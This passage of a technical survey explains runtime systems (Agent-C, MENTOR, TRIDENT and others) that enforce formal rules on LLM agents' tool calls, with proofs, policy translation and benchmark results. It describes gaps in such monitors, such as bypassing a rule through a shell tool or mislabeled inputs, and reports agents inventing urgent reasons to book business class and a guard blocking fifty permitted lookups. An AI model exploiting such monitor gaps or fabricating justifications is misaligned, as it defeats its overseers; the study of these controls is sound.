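| `get_order_details` with the order number | The argument has the right type, but the trace contains no customer lookup, so no continuation can satisfy the login rule. | Agent-C rejects the call and the tool doesn't run. |
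| `find_user_id_by_name_zip` with the customer's name and postcode | The lookup needs no earlier call. | The tool runs and returns the customer's ID. |
| `get_order_details` again | The customer from the lookup owns the order. | The tool may run. |

The model then completed the exchange without breaking a rule. Since the printed login rule covers only email lookups, the version in the experiment must also have accepted a name and postcode. Otherwise, Agent-C would have rejected the second attempt to read the order too.

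Kamath and colleagues report that the model identified the need to authenticate "in the next round of conversation". This suggests that it changed its approach after receiving an error message, not because resampling produced a call to a different tool.

Sometimes no compliant action gives the user what they asked for. In another task, a customer, Sophia Hernandez, correctly identified herself and then asked for a refund on someone else's order, insisting that the other account was also hers. Agent-C rejected the call to read the order because the order's owner didn't match the lookup, and the agent eventually transferred her to a human employee. In an airline task, a user wanted to cancel another passenger's reservation. Agent-C blocked the agent from reading or cancelling it, and that session also ended with a transfer.

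### The IBM decoding monitor

Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents*, had already built a system at IBM that cuts and regenerates text according to a temporal specification. Their rules concern the kinds of step an agent writes, such as a thought, an action or an answer. Each kind has a marker in square brackets that the model writes to begin the step. In their format, a specification for the shop could look like this:

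```
(define shop-agent
  (:states
    (Request (:text "[Request]"))
    (Lookup (:text "[Lookup]"))
    (Customer (:text "[Customer]") (:flags :env-input))
    (Action (:text "[Action]"))
    (Result (:text "[Result]") (:flags :env-input))
    (Reply (:text "[Reply]")))
  (:behavior
    (next Request Lookup Customer
      (until (next Action Result) Reply))))
```

The flag `:env-input` marks a step whose text comes from a tool. `next` puts steps in order, `or` offers alternatives, and `until` repeats its first part until the second begins. The assistant must therefore look up the customer first, then take any number of actions, and then reply. The software turns the formula into a finite-state machine and uses it to monitor the output.

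The model writes until it reaches a set length or the marker of a step that a tool supplies. The monitor then splits the text at the markers and checks the steps in order. If it finds an illegal step, it cuts that step and everything after it, adds the start of a legal step, and returns the text to the model to continue. For example, if the model writes `[Action]` straight after the request, the monitor replaces it with `[Lookup]`, the only legal choice, and the model fills in the rest.

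When several steps are legal, the monitor adds only the opening characters that all their markers share. After a result in the shop, the legal markers are `[Action]` and `[Reply]`, whose only shared opening character is "[". If the model had written another `[Lookup]`, the monitor would remove it and supply "[", which the model had already written. With greedy decoding, which Crouse and colleagues used for their agents, the model could easily write `[Lookup]` again. The correction therefore constrains the model most when the specification allows only one next step.

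The monitor needs only text from the model, so it works with commercial models. Crouse and colleagues have the monitor check text in large chunks because they assume most of it will be correct. LMQL stops the model at every step when it runs this kind of agent, so it sends the prompt more often.

Unlike Agent-C, the monitor can't check the data in a step, so a lookup that finds nobody still satisfies the shop specification. The experiments compare agent designs, all running under the monitor, so they don't show how much the enforcement helps. The best-known design, ReAct, takes one action at a time, while the paper's own design, PASS, takes several independent actions together and summarises the results. PASS answered 34.7% of questions correctly on the HotpotQA test, compared with 28.7% for ReAct, but PASS without the summaries scored 25.7%.

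### LTL rules enforced by rejection sampling

*Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, 2026) describes Autogrammar, a more recent system built at Amazon Web Services that uses retries to enforce LTL formulas on an agent's choice of tools. Autogrammar works out the grammar of a query language from documentation and logs of valid and invalid queries. Its tools propose a grammar, test it, add or remove examples, generate new test strings and return the final result.

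They model the agent as a Kripke structure, a set of states with permitted transitions between them and labels for what is true in each state. The language model chooses wherever more than one transition is possible, and LTL formulas rule out some of the choices. In a simplified version of their introductory example, the model writes a string of coin flips, and a formula forbids three equal results in a row. After 011, the next flip can't be 1. If the model picks 1 anyway, the software rejects the choice and prompts the model again.

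Testing a grammar is slow, so one rule stops the agent from testing the same grammar x twice unless the examples have changed in between. With *changed* for the addition or removal of an example, the rule is:

G(eval(x) → X(¬eval(x) W changed))

X is the "next" operator. The formula printed in the paper has another "always" before ¬eval(x), which, taken literally, would forbid a second test forever. Another rule sets a deadline, after which the agent's next action must be to return a grammar.

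Cheang and colleagues report that rules of this kind made the agent 3.8 times faster. Much of that gain probably comes from the deadline. For Amazon's log query language, the agent took an average of 461 minutes without the extra rules, which is 3.8 times the 120-minute deadline. With the rules, precision (the share of rejected queries that were invalid) fell only from 99.9% to 98.9%, but the share of invalid queries that the grammars rejected fell from 55.5% to 17.6%.

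A second retry loop then uses the finished grammar. A model writes a complete query, the software checks it against the grammar, and the model gets up to five attempts. A context-free grammar could also be used to mask invalid tokens during generation, but checking finished queries works with any model. In tests with six models, the loop significantly raised the share of queries that ran without error for eight of the ten tasks.

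### Retrying one step or the whole session

Agent-C and Autogrammar both retry a single step and keep everything before it. This has the same bias as masking, even without a penalty on rejected calls, because an early choice stays in place no matter how unlikely it makes a compliant ending. Discarding the whole session after a violation and starting again would remove the bias, but could take many attempts if few sessions comply. It is also impractical once a tool has issued a refund or sent an email, unless the attempts run in a simulation.

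Shihab and colleagues try to make whole-session retries more efficient by recording dead ends. If one attempt hits a dead end by reading an order without a login, their system can exclude that step from every later attempt that reaches the same state, even by a different route. In small simulated workflows, the method reproduced the correct distribution almost exactly, even when only about 6 sessions in 100 million complied. Masking could produce a distribution as far as 0.97 from the correct one, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

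However, sharing dead ends between routes didn't save work overall. CARS, an earlier method that stores dead ends separately for each route, needed about 6% fewer sampling steps. The number of histories the new method has to examine may also grow exponentially with session length, which makes it unsuitable for open-ended customer conversations.

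## What the guarantees cover and what they leave out

An enforcement system is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rules, and complete if it lets through everything the rules permit. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A system that refused every tool call would be sound for the shop's login rule, but useless to customers. The proofs for Agent-C and TRIDENT establish soundness under stated conditions, so they guarantee compliance only when those conditions hold.

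### Agent-C's two theorems

Kamath and colleagues prove one theorem about single calls and another about whole sessions. The first theorem applies to a compliant trace, meaning one that can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rules. If Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace remains compliant after that call is added. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will go on to satisfy the rules.

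The proof covers every point where the algorithm returns a call. The algorithm returns an ordinary call only after Z3 has found that the rules can still be satisfied. The only other call it can return is `emit_error`, which can't break a rule because no rule mentions it.

This last step works only because the language has no "next" operator. Suppose a developer added one, as Kamath and colleagues suggest is possible, and required a confirmation in the step immediately after each return. If the model then ran out of attempts to write the confirmation, `emit_error` would take up that step and break the rule.

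The session theorem covers every session that starts with an empty trace and ends with End_safe. Every prefix of the session's trace is compliant, and because nothing can follow End_safe, the finished trace satisfies every rule, including obligations.

Kamath and colleagues prove this by induction, showing that each of the agent's operations (generating a call, recording it, running the tool, passing the result to the model and finishing) preserves compliance. The proof step for running the tool fails in the earlier expired-card example, because the result of the card check makes a compliant trace non-compliant.

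The theorem is still true, because a shorter argument proves it without this step. Agent-C records End_safe only after Z3 has confirmed that the whole trace satisfies the rules if it ends there. Every earlier prefix is then compliant, because the finished trace is a continuation of it that satisfies the rules. The session with the expired card never reaches End_safe, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

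What a developer can rely on therefore depends on how the session ends:

| State of the session | Rules such as "never" and "only after" | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Ended with End_safe | Kept | Fulfilled |
| Ended with End_error | Kept | Possibly unmet |
| Still running, or crashed | Kept so far | Possibly unmet |

A contradictory specification makes the session theorem true but useless, because no session under it can end with End_safe.

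### TRIDENT's guarantee for texts of limited length

TRIDENT's guarantee covers obligations, such as including a particular word before the text ends. Collura and colleagues assume that the automaton starts at most T tokens from an accepting state, where T is the maximum length of the text, and that TRIDENT applies its distance rule at every step. Under these assumptions, the finished text satisfies the formula.

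The proof uses induction on the number of tokens written. After t tokens, every partial text that TRIDENT keeps is at most T − t tokens from acceptance. This holds at the start by assumption, and TRIDENT removes any token that would make it false. After T tokens the distance is at most zero, so the text has reached an accepting state. In the "cat" and "politician" example, where the starting distance is 5, the theorem applies with a limit of 20 tokens but not with 4.

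Collura and colleagues list the growing push towards required words as one of the theorem's conditions, but the proof by induction doesn't use it. The mask alone ensures that the text complies, and the push affects only how well the text reads.

The proof by induction needs a permitted token at every step. One always exists in the automaton, because a state at distance 4 has a next step that leads closer to acceptance. But the published pseudocode can remove every token near the deadline, as it did in the middle of "politician", so the proof applies only to a version corrected to handle unfinished words.

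### A machine-checked proof for grammars

A computer can catch gaps of this kind if the proof is written in a language it can check. In *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027) give such a proof in the language Lean for GreatGramma, an algorithm that masks tokens so that a model's output follows a grammar, such as JSON's. To their knowledge, this is the first machine-checked proof to cover a grammar-masking algorithm for language models from end to end.

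Let w be a sequence of tokens that the model could still extend into a grammatical text, and let v be a candidate for the next token. Bhat and colleagues prove that GreatGramma's mask is both sound and complete. It allows v exactly when some further sequence of tokens u makes the text of wvu grammatical, and it allows the end marker exactly when the text of w is already grammatical.

Grammar masks, like other masks, are difficult to compute because tokens don't line up with the grammar's units, such as numbers and brackets. A program called a lexer groups the characters into units, and a parser checks their order. Whether a token is allowed can depend on everything written so far. In a grammar for sums with brackets, for example, a closing bracket is allowed after `(1` but not after `1`. GreatGramma works out in advance whether most tokens are allowed, and during generation it checks only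 those that depend on open brackets.

The main step of the proof shows that an unfinished piece of text limits only the next unit the lexer can produce. After that, the model can write whatever sequence of units the parser still needs, because it can always put whitespace between them. This requires a whitespace character that ends any unit before it and that the parser ignores. Bhat and colleagues showed that a small JSON-like language meets this requirement, with a line break as the separator. Languages in which whitespace carries meaning, such as Python and YAML, may not meet it.

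While working on the proof, Bhat and colleagues found a bug in GreatGramma's published design. Suppose one kind of unit consists of "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on. After "ab", the lexer is back in its starting state, although the unit is incomplete. To let an empty text end, the published design accepted the end marker whenever the lexer was in that state. It therefore also accepted the end marker after "ab". They fixed this by adding a separate starting state that the lexer can't return to in the middle of a unit.

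The theorem covers only syntax. With a suitable grammar, it could guarantee that a tool call is well-formed JSON, but a well-formed call can still retrieve a stranger's order. Agent-C's theorems do cover the sequence of calls, but Kamath and colleagues proved them by hand for pseudocode, so a bug in the running program could still break a rule even if the theorems are correct.

### What a monitor can enforce

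The gap between "never" rules and "eventually" rules also exists for other programs. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's actions and halt the program before it does something forbidden. It shows that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are the "never" rules.

A monitor that works by halting the program can enforce only safety properties, because it must decide whether to halt based on the actions so far. If it halts at some prefix, it halts every run that begins with that prefix. To avoid halting permitted runs, it may halt only when no continuation could comply. It can therefore stop every violation only if every violating run has such a prefix, which is the definition of a safety property.

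The monitor can enforce the login rule by refusing to let the assistant read an order before anyone has authenticated. It can't enforce the confirmation rule by halting the assistant after it registers a return, because that would prevent the confirmation the rule requires.

A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can stop the event that would violate it. Agent-C can block a call but not its result, so it can't enforce the earlier rule that every customer lookup must succeed, even though that rule is a safety property.

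Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker gave monitors more power in their 2005 paper *Edit Automata*. An edit automaton can suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action of its own. Ligatti and colleagues also required it to preserve runs that already comply, which rules out a monitor that blocks everything.

With these powers, a monitor can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. It holds actions back until the whole sequence is acceptable, then releases them together. In the shop example, it would hold back the return until the assistant also proposed the confirmation. If the assistant stopped before that, neither action would happen and the rule would still be satisfied.

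Holding calls back suits calls that don't depend on each other's results, but it works poorly when the agent needs those results. If the confirmation has to contain a return number, the assistant can't write it until the return has gone through, but the monitor won't release the return call until it has the confirmation.

TRIDENT can enforce obligations because the required action is itself text, which the mask can force the model to write. Forcing a tool call is harder because the tool may fail, and because a mask can ensure that an email address is correctly formatted but not that it belongs to the customer.

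### A return without a confirmation

Suppose the shop has a tool for sending confirmations and adds this rule:

```
After(return_items(order_id=o1), True,
      send_confirmation(order_id=o2), o1 == o2)
```

Sofia Li's assistant authenticates her, registers her return and then writes a closing message without sending the confirmation. No call has broken the rule, and the return is already in the database. Different systems respond as follows:

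| System | Response | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Ends the session with End_error and withholds the closing message | The return stays registered and nobody sends the confirmation |
| MENTOR | Refuses to let the agent finish and suggests sending the confirmation | The model can make other calls until it reaches a set limit, after which it may finish |
| AgentSpec, with a rule that triggers at the end | Sends the confirmation itself | The developer must have specified the contents, and the tool may fail |
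| A monitor that holds calls back | Never registers the return | The customer doesn't get the return she asked for |

In Agent-C and MENTOR, the rule holds only if the model makes the required calls. End_error alerts the surrounding software that calls may be outstanding, so the shop could pass the session to an employee, but it doesn't repair anything. A simpler solution is to avoid the obligation by having one tool both register the return and send the confirmation, so the shop's own software guarantees the second step.

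### What the proofs take for granted

The theorems cover whether the trace follows the formal rules. The shop's safety also depends on assumptions that the enforcement system doesn't check.

One assumption behind the guarantees is that the rules express the policy. The shop's policy allows refunds to "an existing gift card", but Kamath and colleagues' rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text `gift_card`, including a gift card that belongs to someone else. In τ-bench this does no harm, because the tool itself checks the customer's profile. If the tool had no such check, Agent-C could approve a refund to someone else's card and its theorem would still hold.

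Agent-C also depends on accurate results from the functions that read the tools' data. If one of them read from a copy of the database that was a minute out of date, it could report an order as pending after it had shipped. Agent-C would then allow a cancellation that the policy forbids.

Even a correct answer can become outdated before the tool runs. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data, but in a real shop the warehouse might ship the order between Agent-C's check and the cancellation. The tool can prevent this by rechecking the order's status in the same database transaction as the cancellation. A rule that allows one refund per session also doesn't stop a customer from getting two refunds by opening two chats, because each chat has its own trace.

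Every relevant action must also pass through a tool that the rules mention. The rule `Forall(rm(path=p), p != "/root")` applies only to the tool `rm`. If the agent has another tool that runs arbitrary shell commands, it can delete `/root` without calling the `rm` tool. The developer could write rules for the shell tool, but a condition on the command text would have to catch each of the many ways to write that deletion.

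MENTOR also assumes that a separate language model, the labeler, correctly converts tasks and tool results from ordinary language into facts that the rules can use. For the travel assistant, the labeler turns the user's request into a record of the origin, destination, travel class and whether the trip is urgent. It also assigns the distance tool's answer to a fixed category. If it put a 450 km trip in the category for 500 km or more, MENTOR would allow a flight that the manual forbids, even if all its later reasoning were correct. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the labeler adds variability.

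Taking these facts from the request is still safer than trusting the agent. Anand and colleagues found that agents often invented an urgent reason and then tried to book business class. Agent-C's shop rules are open to the same problem where they rely on `action_confirmed`, because the model itself records that the customer has agreed.

Agent-C needs no labeler because it compares results as exact text, but exact comparison can also fail. The login rule recognises a failed lookup by the message "Error: user not found". If a developer reworded the message, a rule that checked only for the original wording would count the failed lookup as a login. The printed rule would still block the read, because it also compares the result with the order's owner.

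### What a sound system can still get wrong

Agent-C refuses a call, even a permitted one, if Z3 doesn't reach an answer in time. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the same problem, which checks C programs while a model writes them. It can, for example, stop the model from dividing by a number that might be zero. The proof that the system is sound and complete assumes an ideal solver that always reaches an answer.

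Real solvers sometimes return "unknown". AGDecode can then reject the token, which is safe but may block a correct program, or let the model continue and check again when more of the program exists. Continuing is reasonable for a program that nobody has run yet, but it would be dangerous for a refund, because a later check can't bring the money back. For calls with lasting effects, only refusal preserves the guarantee.

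A sound system may also never finish the task. A session with no tool calls satisfies the login rule, and an agent that keeps producing error calls breaks no rule. Anand and colleagues observed agents repeating blocked calls when a guard gave them no guidance, which is why MENTOR suggests a next step. That makes progress more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The assistant can also complete the wrong task, such as by identifying the customer's order correctly but returning the wrong item from it.

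Agent-C and MENTOR don't check whether the model's ordinary text is true. After Agent-C blocks a refund, the assistant can still tell the customer that the money is on its way. It can also give harmful advice or invent the contents of an order it was never allowed to read. Anand and colleagues state that MENTOR can't ensure such text is correct and isn't applicable where the agent has to interact with people. TRIDENT does constrain text, but a sentence with every required word in the right order can still be false.

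Finally, an agent can cause harm that no rule forbids. τ-bench's authentication step only finds the customer's record, so someone who knows Sofia Li's email address can pass as her, read her orders and cancel the ones that haven't shipped. Every call in that session would comply with the login rule, because the tools' data correctly show that the orders belong to the customer the lookup found. The session also wouldn't count as harmful under Kamath and colleagues' measure, which includes only sessions where the agent broke the policy.

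## Turning written policies into formal rules

Companies write their policies in English for human employees, so a person or a model has to translate them into formal rules before a system can enforce them. The system then applies the rule it receives, even if that rule doesn't match the company's policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that recent systems provide strong guarantees for enforcement but typically leave translation to a language model whose output nobody validates.

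An English sentence can have more than one reasonable translation. The shop's policy tells the agent to "confirm the user ID by email or name+zip before proceeding with any task". Suppose a customer wants to cancel one order and return another. The sentence could require one identification per session or a new one for each task. Let *auth* be true where a lookup finds the customer, and *act* where the assistant cancels an order or registers a return. The two readings are:

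- Once per session: ¬act W auth
- Before every task: (¬act W auth) ∧ G(act → N(¬act W auth))

N is the "weak next" operator, which applies a formula to the next step if there is one. The second rule therefore starts afresh after each task. The readings disagree about this session:

| Step | Call | Once per session | Before every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Look up the customer by email and find a record | Allowed | Allowed |
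| 1 | Cancel the first order | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | Register a return for the second order | Allowed | Violation |

Agent-C's rules require only one identity lookup per conversation, because any earlier lookup satisfies a Before rule. This means someone else who sits down at an open chat can continue as the customer. If the rules instead required a lookup for each request, a customer with five requests would have to identify herself five times. Both versions are logically consistent, so a solver can't determine which to use, and the shop has to decide.

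### How people misread LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people understand LTL. Most participants answered questions about a panel with red, green and blue lights. They translated English sentences into formulas and formulas into English:

| Participants | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, written survey | 47% | 23% |
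| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, explaining their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

Formalising a policy means translating from English to LTL, which is the harder direction. The most common error in that direction was leaving out "always" (G). Suppose the shop's developer writes return → F confirm instead of G(return → F confirm). Without G, the formula applies only to the first step of the session. That step is normally a customer lookup, so the formula holds whatever happens later, and the checker doesn't flag a missing confirmation.

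About half of the 57 students confused "until" with "weak until". Some researchers made a subtler mistake when expressing that the red light is on in exactly one state. They wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which requires only that the light eventually goes off for good, so it could flash many times before that. A developer who used this pattern for "issue exactly one refund" would permit several refunds.

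Some wrong answers came from ambiguous English rather than mistakes in logic. In the survey of 57 students, Greenman and colleagues classed 18 answers as correct under a reasonable reading they hadn't intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on at some point, or that it changes from off to on. The participants also had no solver to help them and no real system to test their formulas on.

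Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, used more realistic rules. They asked 215 students at the University of Vienna to formalise requirements from lending, hospital treatment and building renovation. One requirement was that a bank check a customer's privileges and then their creditworthiness before determining the risk of a loan. Each student used one of three notations, and three experts graded how well the answers captured the meaning:

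| Notation | Bachelor's students | Master's students | Participants with at least a year of industry work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | 28.5% | 30.9% | 30.5% |
| Event processing language | 38.2% | 49.7% | 44.5% |
| Property specification patterns | 50.2% | 46.9% | 48.6% |

The patterns are ready-made phrases such as "a precedes b" and "a leads-to b", which resemble Agent-C's Before and After. Predicates like these are probably easier to use than plain LTL, but participants who used the patterns still earned only about half the marks. They had a week to prepare and 90 minutes for the tasks, so engineers with proper training should do better.

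Experts can also make mistakes when translating rules into formulas. Czepa and colleagues give ¬activity₂ U activity₁ as a correct formula for "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". But U (until) requires activity 1 to happen eventually, and the sentence doesn't, so the formula should use weak until.

### How accurately models translate

Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, built a translator for organisations that don't want to send confidential requirements to an outside provider. It runs on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For each requirement, LTLGuard retrieves similar sentences with known formulas and adds them to the prompt. It masks tokens that would break LTL's grammar, and it can return parsing errors to the model for another attempt. On 70 test sentences, the share of formulas with the right meaning was:

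| Model | Model alone | Best LTLGuard configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.5% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 31.4% | 67.1% |
| Phi-3-mini-4B | 24.2% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.1% | 40.0% |

The retrieved examples mattered more than the mask. When Qwen2.5 had the grammar and the mask but no examples, 97.1% of its formulas were valid LTL, but only 50.0% had the right meaning, a lower share than the model achieved alone. The models tested are small and older, so the percentages don't carry over to today's strongest ones.

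Small changes in wording could also change the translation. One configuration translated "Every message is eventually delivered" correctly but turned "No message is left undelivered" into G delivered, which requires a delivery at every step.

On a harder set of 36 sentences, LTLGuard scored 75.0%. Its score fell to 50.0% after Andresel and colleagues removed stored examples with the same structure as the test sentences. Five of the 18 errors in this second test were plausible alternative readings, and counting them as correct would raise the score to 63.9%. One of the five involved the sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", where the condition could mean "not both" or "neither". The model followed whichever reading the stored example used, so a company could use such examples to set its own conventions.

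*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) introduces GraFT, a system that uses models trained specifically for this translation. GraFT first marks the phrases that stand for events, then translates the rest of the sentence using only tokens the grammar permits. It improved accuracy over earlier methods by an average of 5.49%, and by 14.06% on sentences from domains outside its training data.

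LTLGuard also uses a solver to check whether all the formulas can hold together. Andresel and colleagues gave it three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The solver correctly reported a contradiction. When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as G ¬request, meaning nobody ever makes a request. The solver found that this formula contradicted the third requirement, which exposed the error. Without the third requirement, the mistranslation would have passed the check, because a trace with no requests satisfies the other two formulas.

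### MENTOR's translation loop

MENTOR tests a translation on example sessions. Anand and colleagues use three language-model agents and an ordinary checking program:

1. The translator reads the company's manual and the tool descriptions and writes formal rules.
2. The evaluator invents test traces, with calls and results, and labels each one as compliant or non-compliant with the manual.
3. The checking program applies the rules to the traces and reports every disagreement with the evaluator's labels.
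4. The translator revises the rules or contests a label by citing the manual. The evaluator then reviews the objection.
5. The orchestrator coordinates the revisions and settles any remaining disagreements by consulting the manual.

The loop ends when the rules classify all of these traces as the evaluator labeled them, or after a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues regard such agreement as some evidence that the rules fit the manual, but not as proof that they capture every requirement.

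The loop can miss an error if no test trace covers the relevant situation. For the shop's login sentence, a test session with a single task would satisfy both readings. A session with two tasks would not reveal the error either if the translator and the evaluator both interpreted the sentence as requiring only one identification. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share interpretations, and Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for the loop. The loop also has no step for asking the manual's author what a sentence means.

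To measure how much the translating model matters, they had several models write the rules for a set of 47 IT tasks called Operations. One of its rules requires a vulnerability scan before the agent installs software. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed correctly in all three runs:

| Agent | Rules by GPT-5.5 | Rules by Claude Opus 5 | Rules by Claude Sonnet | Rules by Qwen3.8 |
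|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 47% | 38% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3 | 68% | 64% | 34% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 | 79% | 75% | 68% | 55% |

Llama 3.1 lost most of its successes when the rules came from the weaker translators. The drop was smaller for Gemma 4, but Qwen3.8's rules probably helped it little or not at all. Without a shield, Gemma 4 completed at least 51% of the tasks correctly in all five runs, a stricter standard than three out of three.

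MENTOR seems to outperform AgentSpec mostly because of what its rules can express and the guidance it gives the agent, rather than because it translates policies better. Anand and colleagues also used their loop to write rules in AgentSpec's language and compared them with rules from AgentSpec's own generator, using Claude Opus 5 for both. Averaged over four agents and four domains, agents succeeded in all five runs on about 33% of tasks with the loop's AgentSpec rules, 32% with the generator's, and 47% with MENTOR's own rules and shield.

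### The labeler

MENTOR still relies on a language model after the rules are finished, because the labeler described earlier has to turn requests and free-text results into formal events. The specification includes a plain-English instruction for extracting each piece of information from the request. For each free-text result, it lists a few permitted labels, and the labeler must choose one or none.

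The checker always returns the same result for the same labels, but the labels may be wrong. If a labeler were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would label every text in a ten-text session correctly only about 90% of the time. A wrong label can let a forbidden call through, block a necessary one, or create a duty the user never asked for.

Anand and colleagues tested eight labelers on Sneaky Sasquatch, another set of tasks from the same benchmark. These are the shares of tasks with three successful runs out of three:

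| Labeler | Qwen3 as agent | Gemma 4 as agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 68% | 60% |
| Five open-weight models without fine-tuning | 2–7% | 5–9% |

With the untuned labelers, the shield did more harm than good. Without a shield, the same agents succeeded in all five runs on at least 33% (Qwen3) and 23% (Gemma 4) of the tasks. In the retail domain, however, the choice of labeler made little difference.

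The fine-tuned model has only four billion parameters. Anand and colleagues trained it on labels from GPT-4.1 and tested it on benchmarks excluded from its training. A company could therefore run a cheap labeler on its own machines, although training on another model's labels may pass on that model's mistakes.

### Agent-C rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5

Kamath and colleagues tested whether a language model could write Agent-C's rules. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the shop's policy, the tool descriptions and a complete rule for cancelling orders as an example. The prompt also listed the database checks and explained how to use them. With the generated rules, the agent Qwen3-8B broke no rules and completed 42.11% of the retail tasks, the same results as with the hand-written rules.

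The test covered one small agent model and one benchmark, and its customers weren't trying to get around the policy. A rule that is too permissive may look perfect in such a test because nobody tries the actions it wrongly allows.

The paper prints a hand-written rule and Claude's rule side by side for one tool, which reads a customer's profile. The hand-written rule requires the profile to belong to the customer the lookup found. Claude's rule, as printed, requires a successful lookup but accepts any customer ID, so someone could identify herself and then ask for a stranger's profile. Kamath and colleagues nevertheless describe both rules as correct.

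Claude's version has six extra Before rules, which require the assistant to read the profile before it cancels, changes, returns or exchanges an order. Claude joined them with "or", so the group holds as long as any one of the six does. In a session with no cancellations, the cancellation rule holds automatically, and the other five have no effect. So the two sets of rules aren't necessarily equivalent, even though they gave the same results on the benchmark.

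### Settling ambiguous sentences

Some translators try to detect bad rules before anyone uses them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates agent instructions into Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon Web Services, and uses a language model to judge whether each rule matches the original text. Li and colleagues instruct VIGIL's translating model to use only names and values from its inputs and to write "Unsupported" if it can't connect a rule to them. Developers can then see which sentences the system won't enforce. An ambiguous sentence can still pass both safeguards, because each of its readings may be easy to formalise and faithful to the text.

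Human corrections can make translations much more accurate. Andresel and colleagues cite results for nl2spec, an earlier translator that breaks a sentence into parts and shows the user a formula for each. On the same 36 hard sentences, nl2spec with the model Codex scored at most 58.3% by itself and 86.1% after users corrected it. Andresel and colleagues also describe LLMon, which generates several readings of a requirement and shows the user some traces on which those readings differ.

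A solver can find such a trace by searching for a session that satisfies one formula and violates the other. For the login sentence, the shortest such trace is the session at the start of this section, with one lookup followed by a cancellation and a return. A shop manager who doesn't know formal logic can say whether the assistant should have asked for identification again before the return.

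## Measured effects on compliance, task success and cost

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. In one, a customer wants a refund sent to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the order, and threatens to complain if the agent refuses. Other customers try to change a stranger's order or refuse to identify themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer in every session.

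Kamath and colleagues used five models as agents: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, DynaGuard and no guard on the Qwen3 models, but only with no guard on the two commercial models. They translated the policies into AgentSpec's language themselves and gave DynaGuard's judge model the policy documents directly. Each guard rejected the calls it classified as violations, and the agent then received an error message. They ran each test three times.

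Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. Utility is the share it completed correctly without breaking a rule. Harm is the share of adversarial tasks in which the agent broke the policy and made the calls that Kamath and colleagues listed as malicious for that task.

### Results on ordinary tasks

| Agent | Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
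|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Agent-C | 100% | 52.8% | 100% | 35.2% |
| | AgentSpec | 85.2% | 32.0% | 73.3% | 34.0% |
| | DynaGuard | 79.8% | 8.4% | 74.7% | 24.0% |
| | None | 31.4% | 17.5% | 30.7% | 14.7% |
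| Qwen3-8B | Agent-C | 100% | 42.1% | 100% | 39.3% |
| | AgentSpec | 85.8% | 29.4% | 65.3% | 26.7% |
| | DynaGuard | 69.2% | 7.2% | 65.8% | 16.8% |
| | None | 23.5% | 11.3% | 34.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |

Agent-C had the highest utility in all but one comparison. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec reached 38.7% and Agent-C 35.8%, a difference of one to two tasks out of 50. AgentSpec's agent broke a rule in about a fifth of the airline tasks, but its utility excludes those tasks.

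A task counts toward utility only if the agent follows the rules, so a guard can raise utility just by preventing violations. Without a guard, Qwen3-32B broke a rule in 62% of retail tasks, so its utility could not exceed 37.7% even if it completed every task. Some of Agent-C's gain in utility therefore probably comes from tasks that the agent would have completed without a guard, but while breaking a rule.

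DynaGuard raised conformance but blocked so much that utility in retail fell below its level with no guard. Anand and colleagues later observed the same problem in their tests. In one airline session, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because the agent had not asked the user for confirmation, although the manual required confirmation only for certain actions.

A model can follow the rules and still fail the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of airline tasks without a guard. Agent-C prevented all of these violations, but utility rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Utility rose by 1.5 to 4.8 points across the two commercial models.

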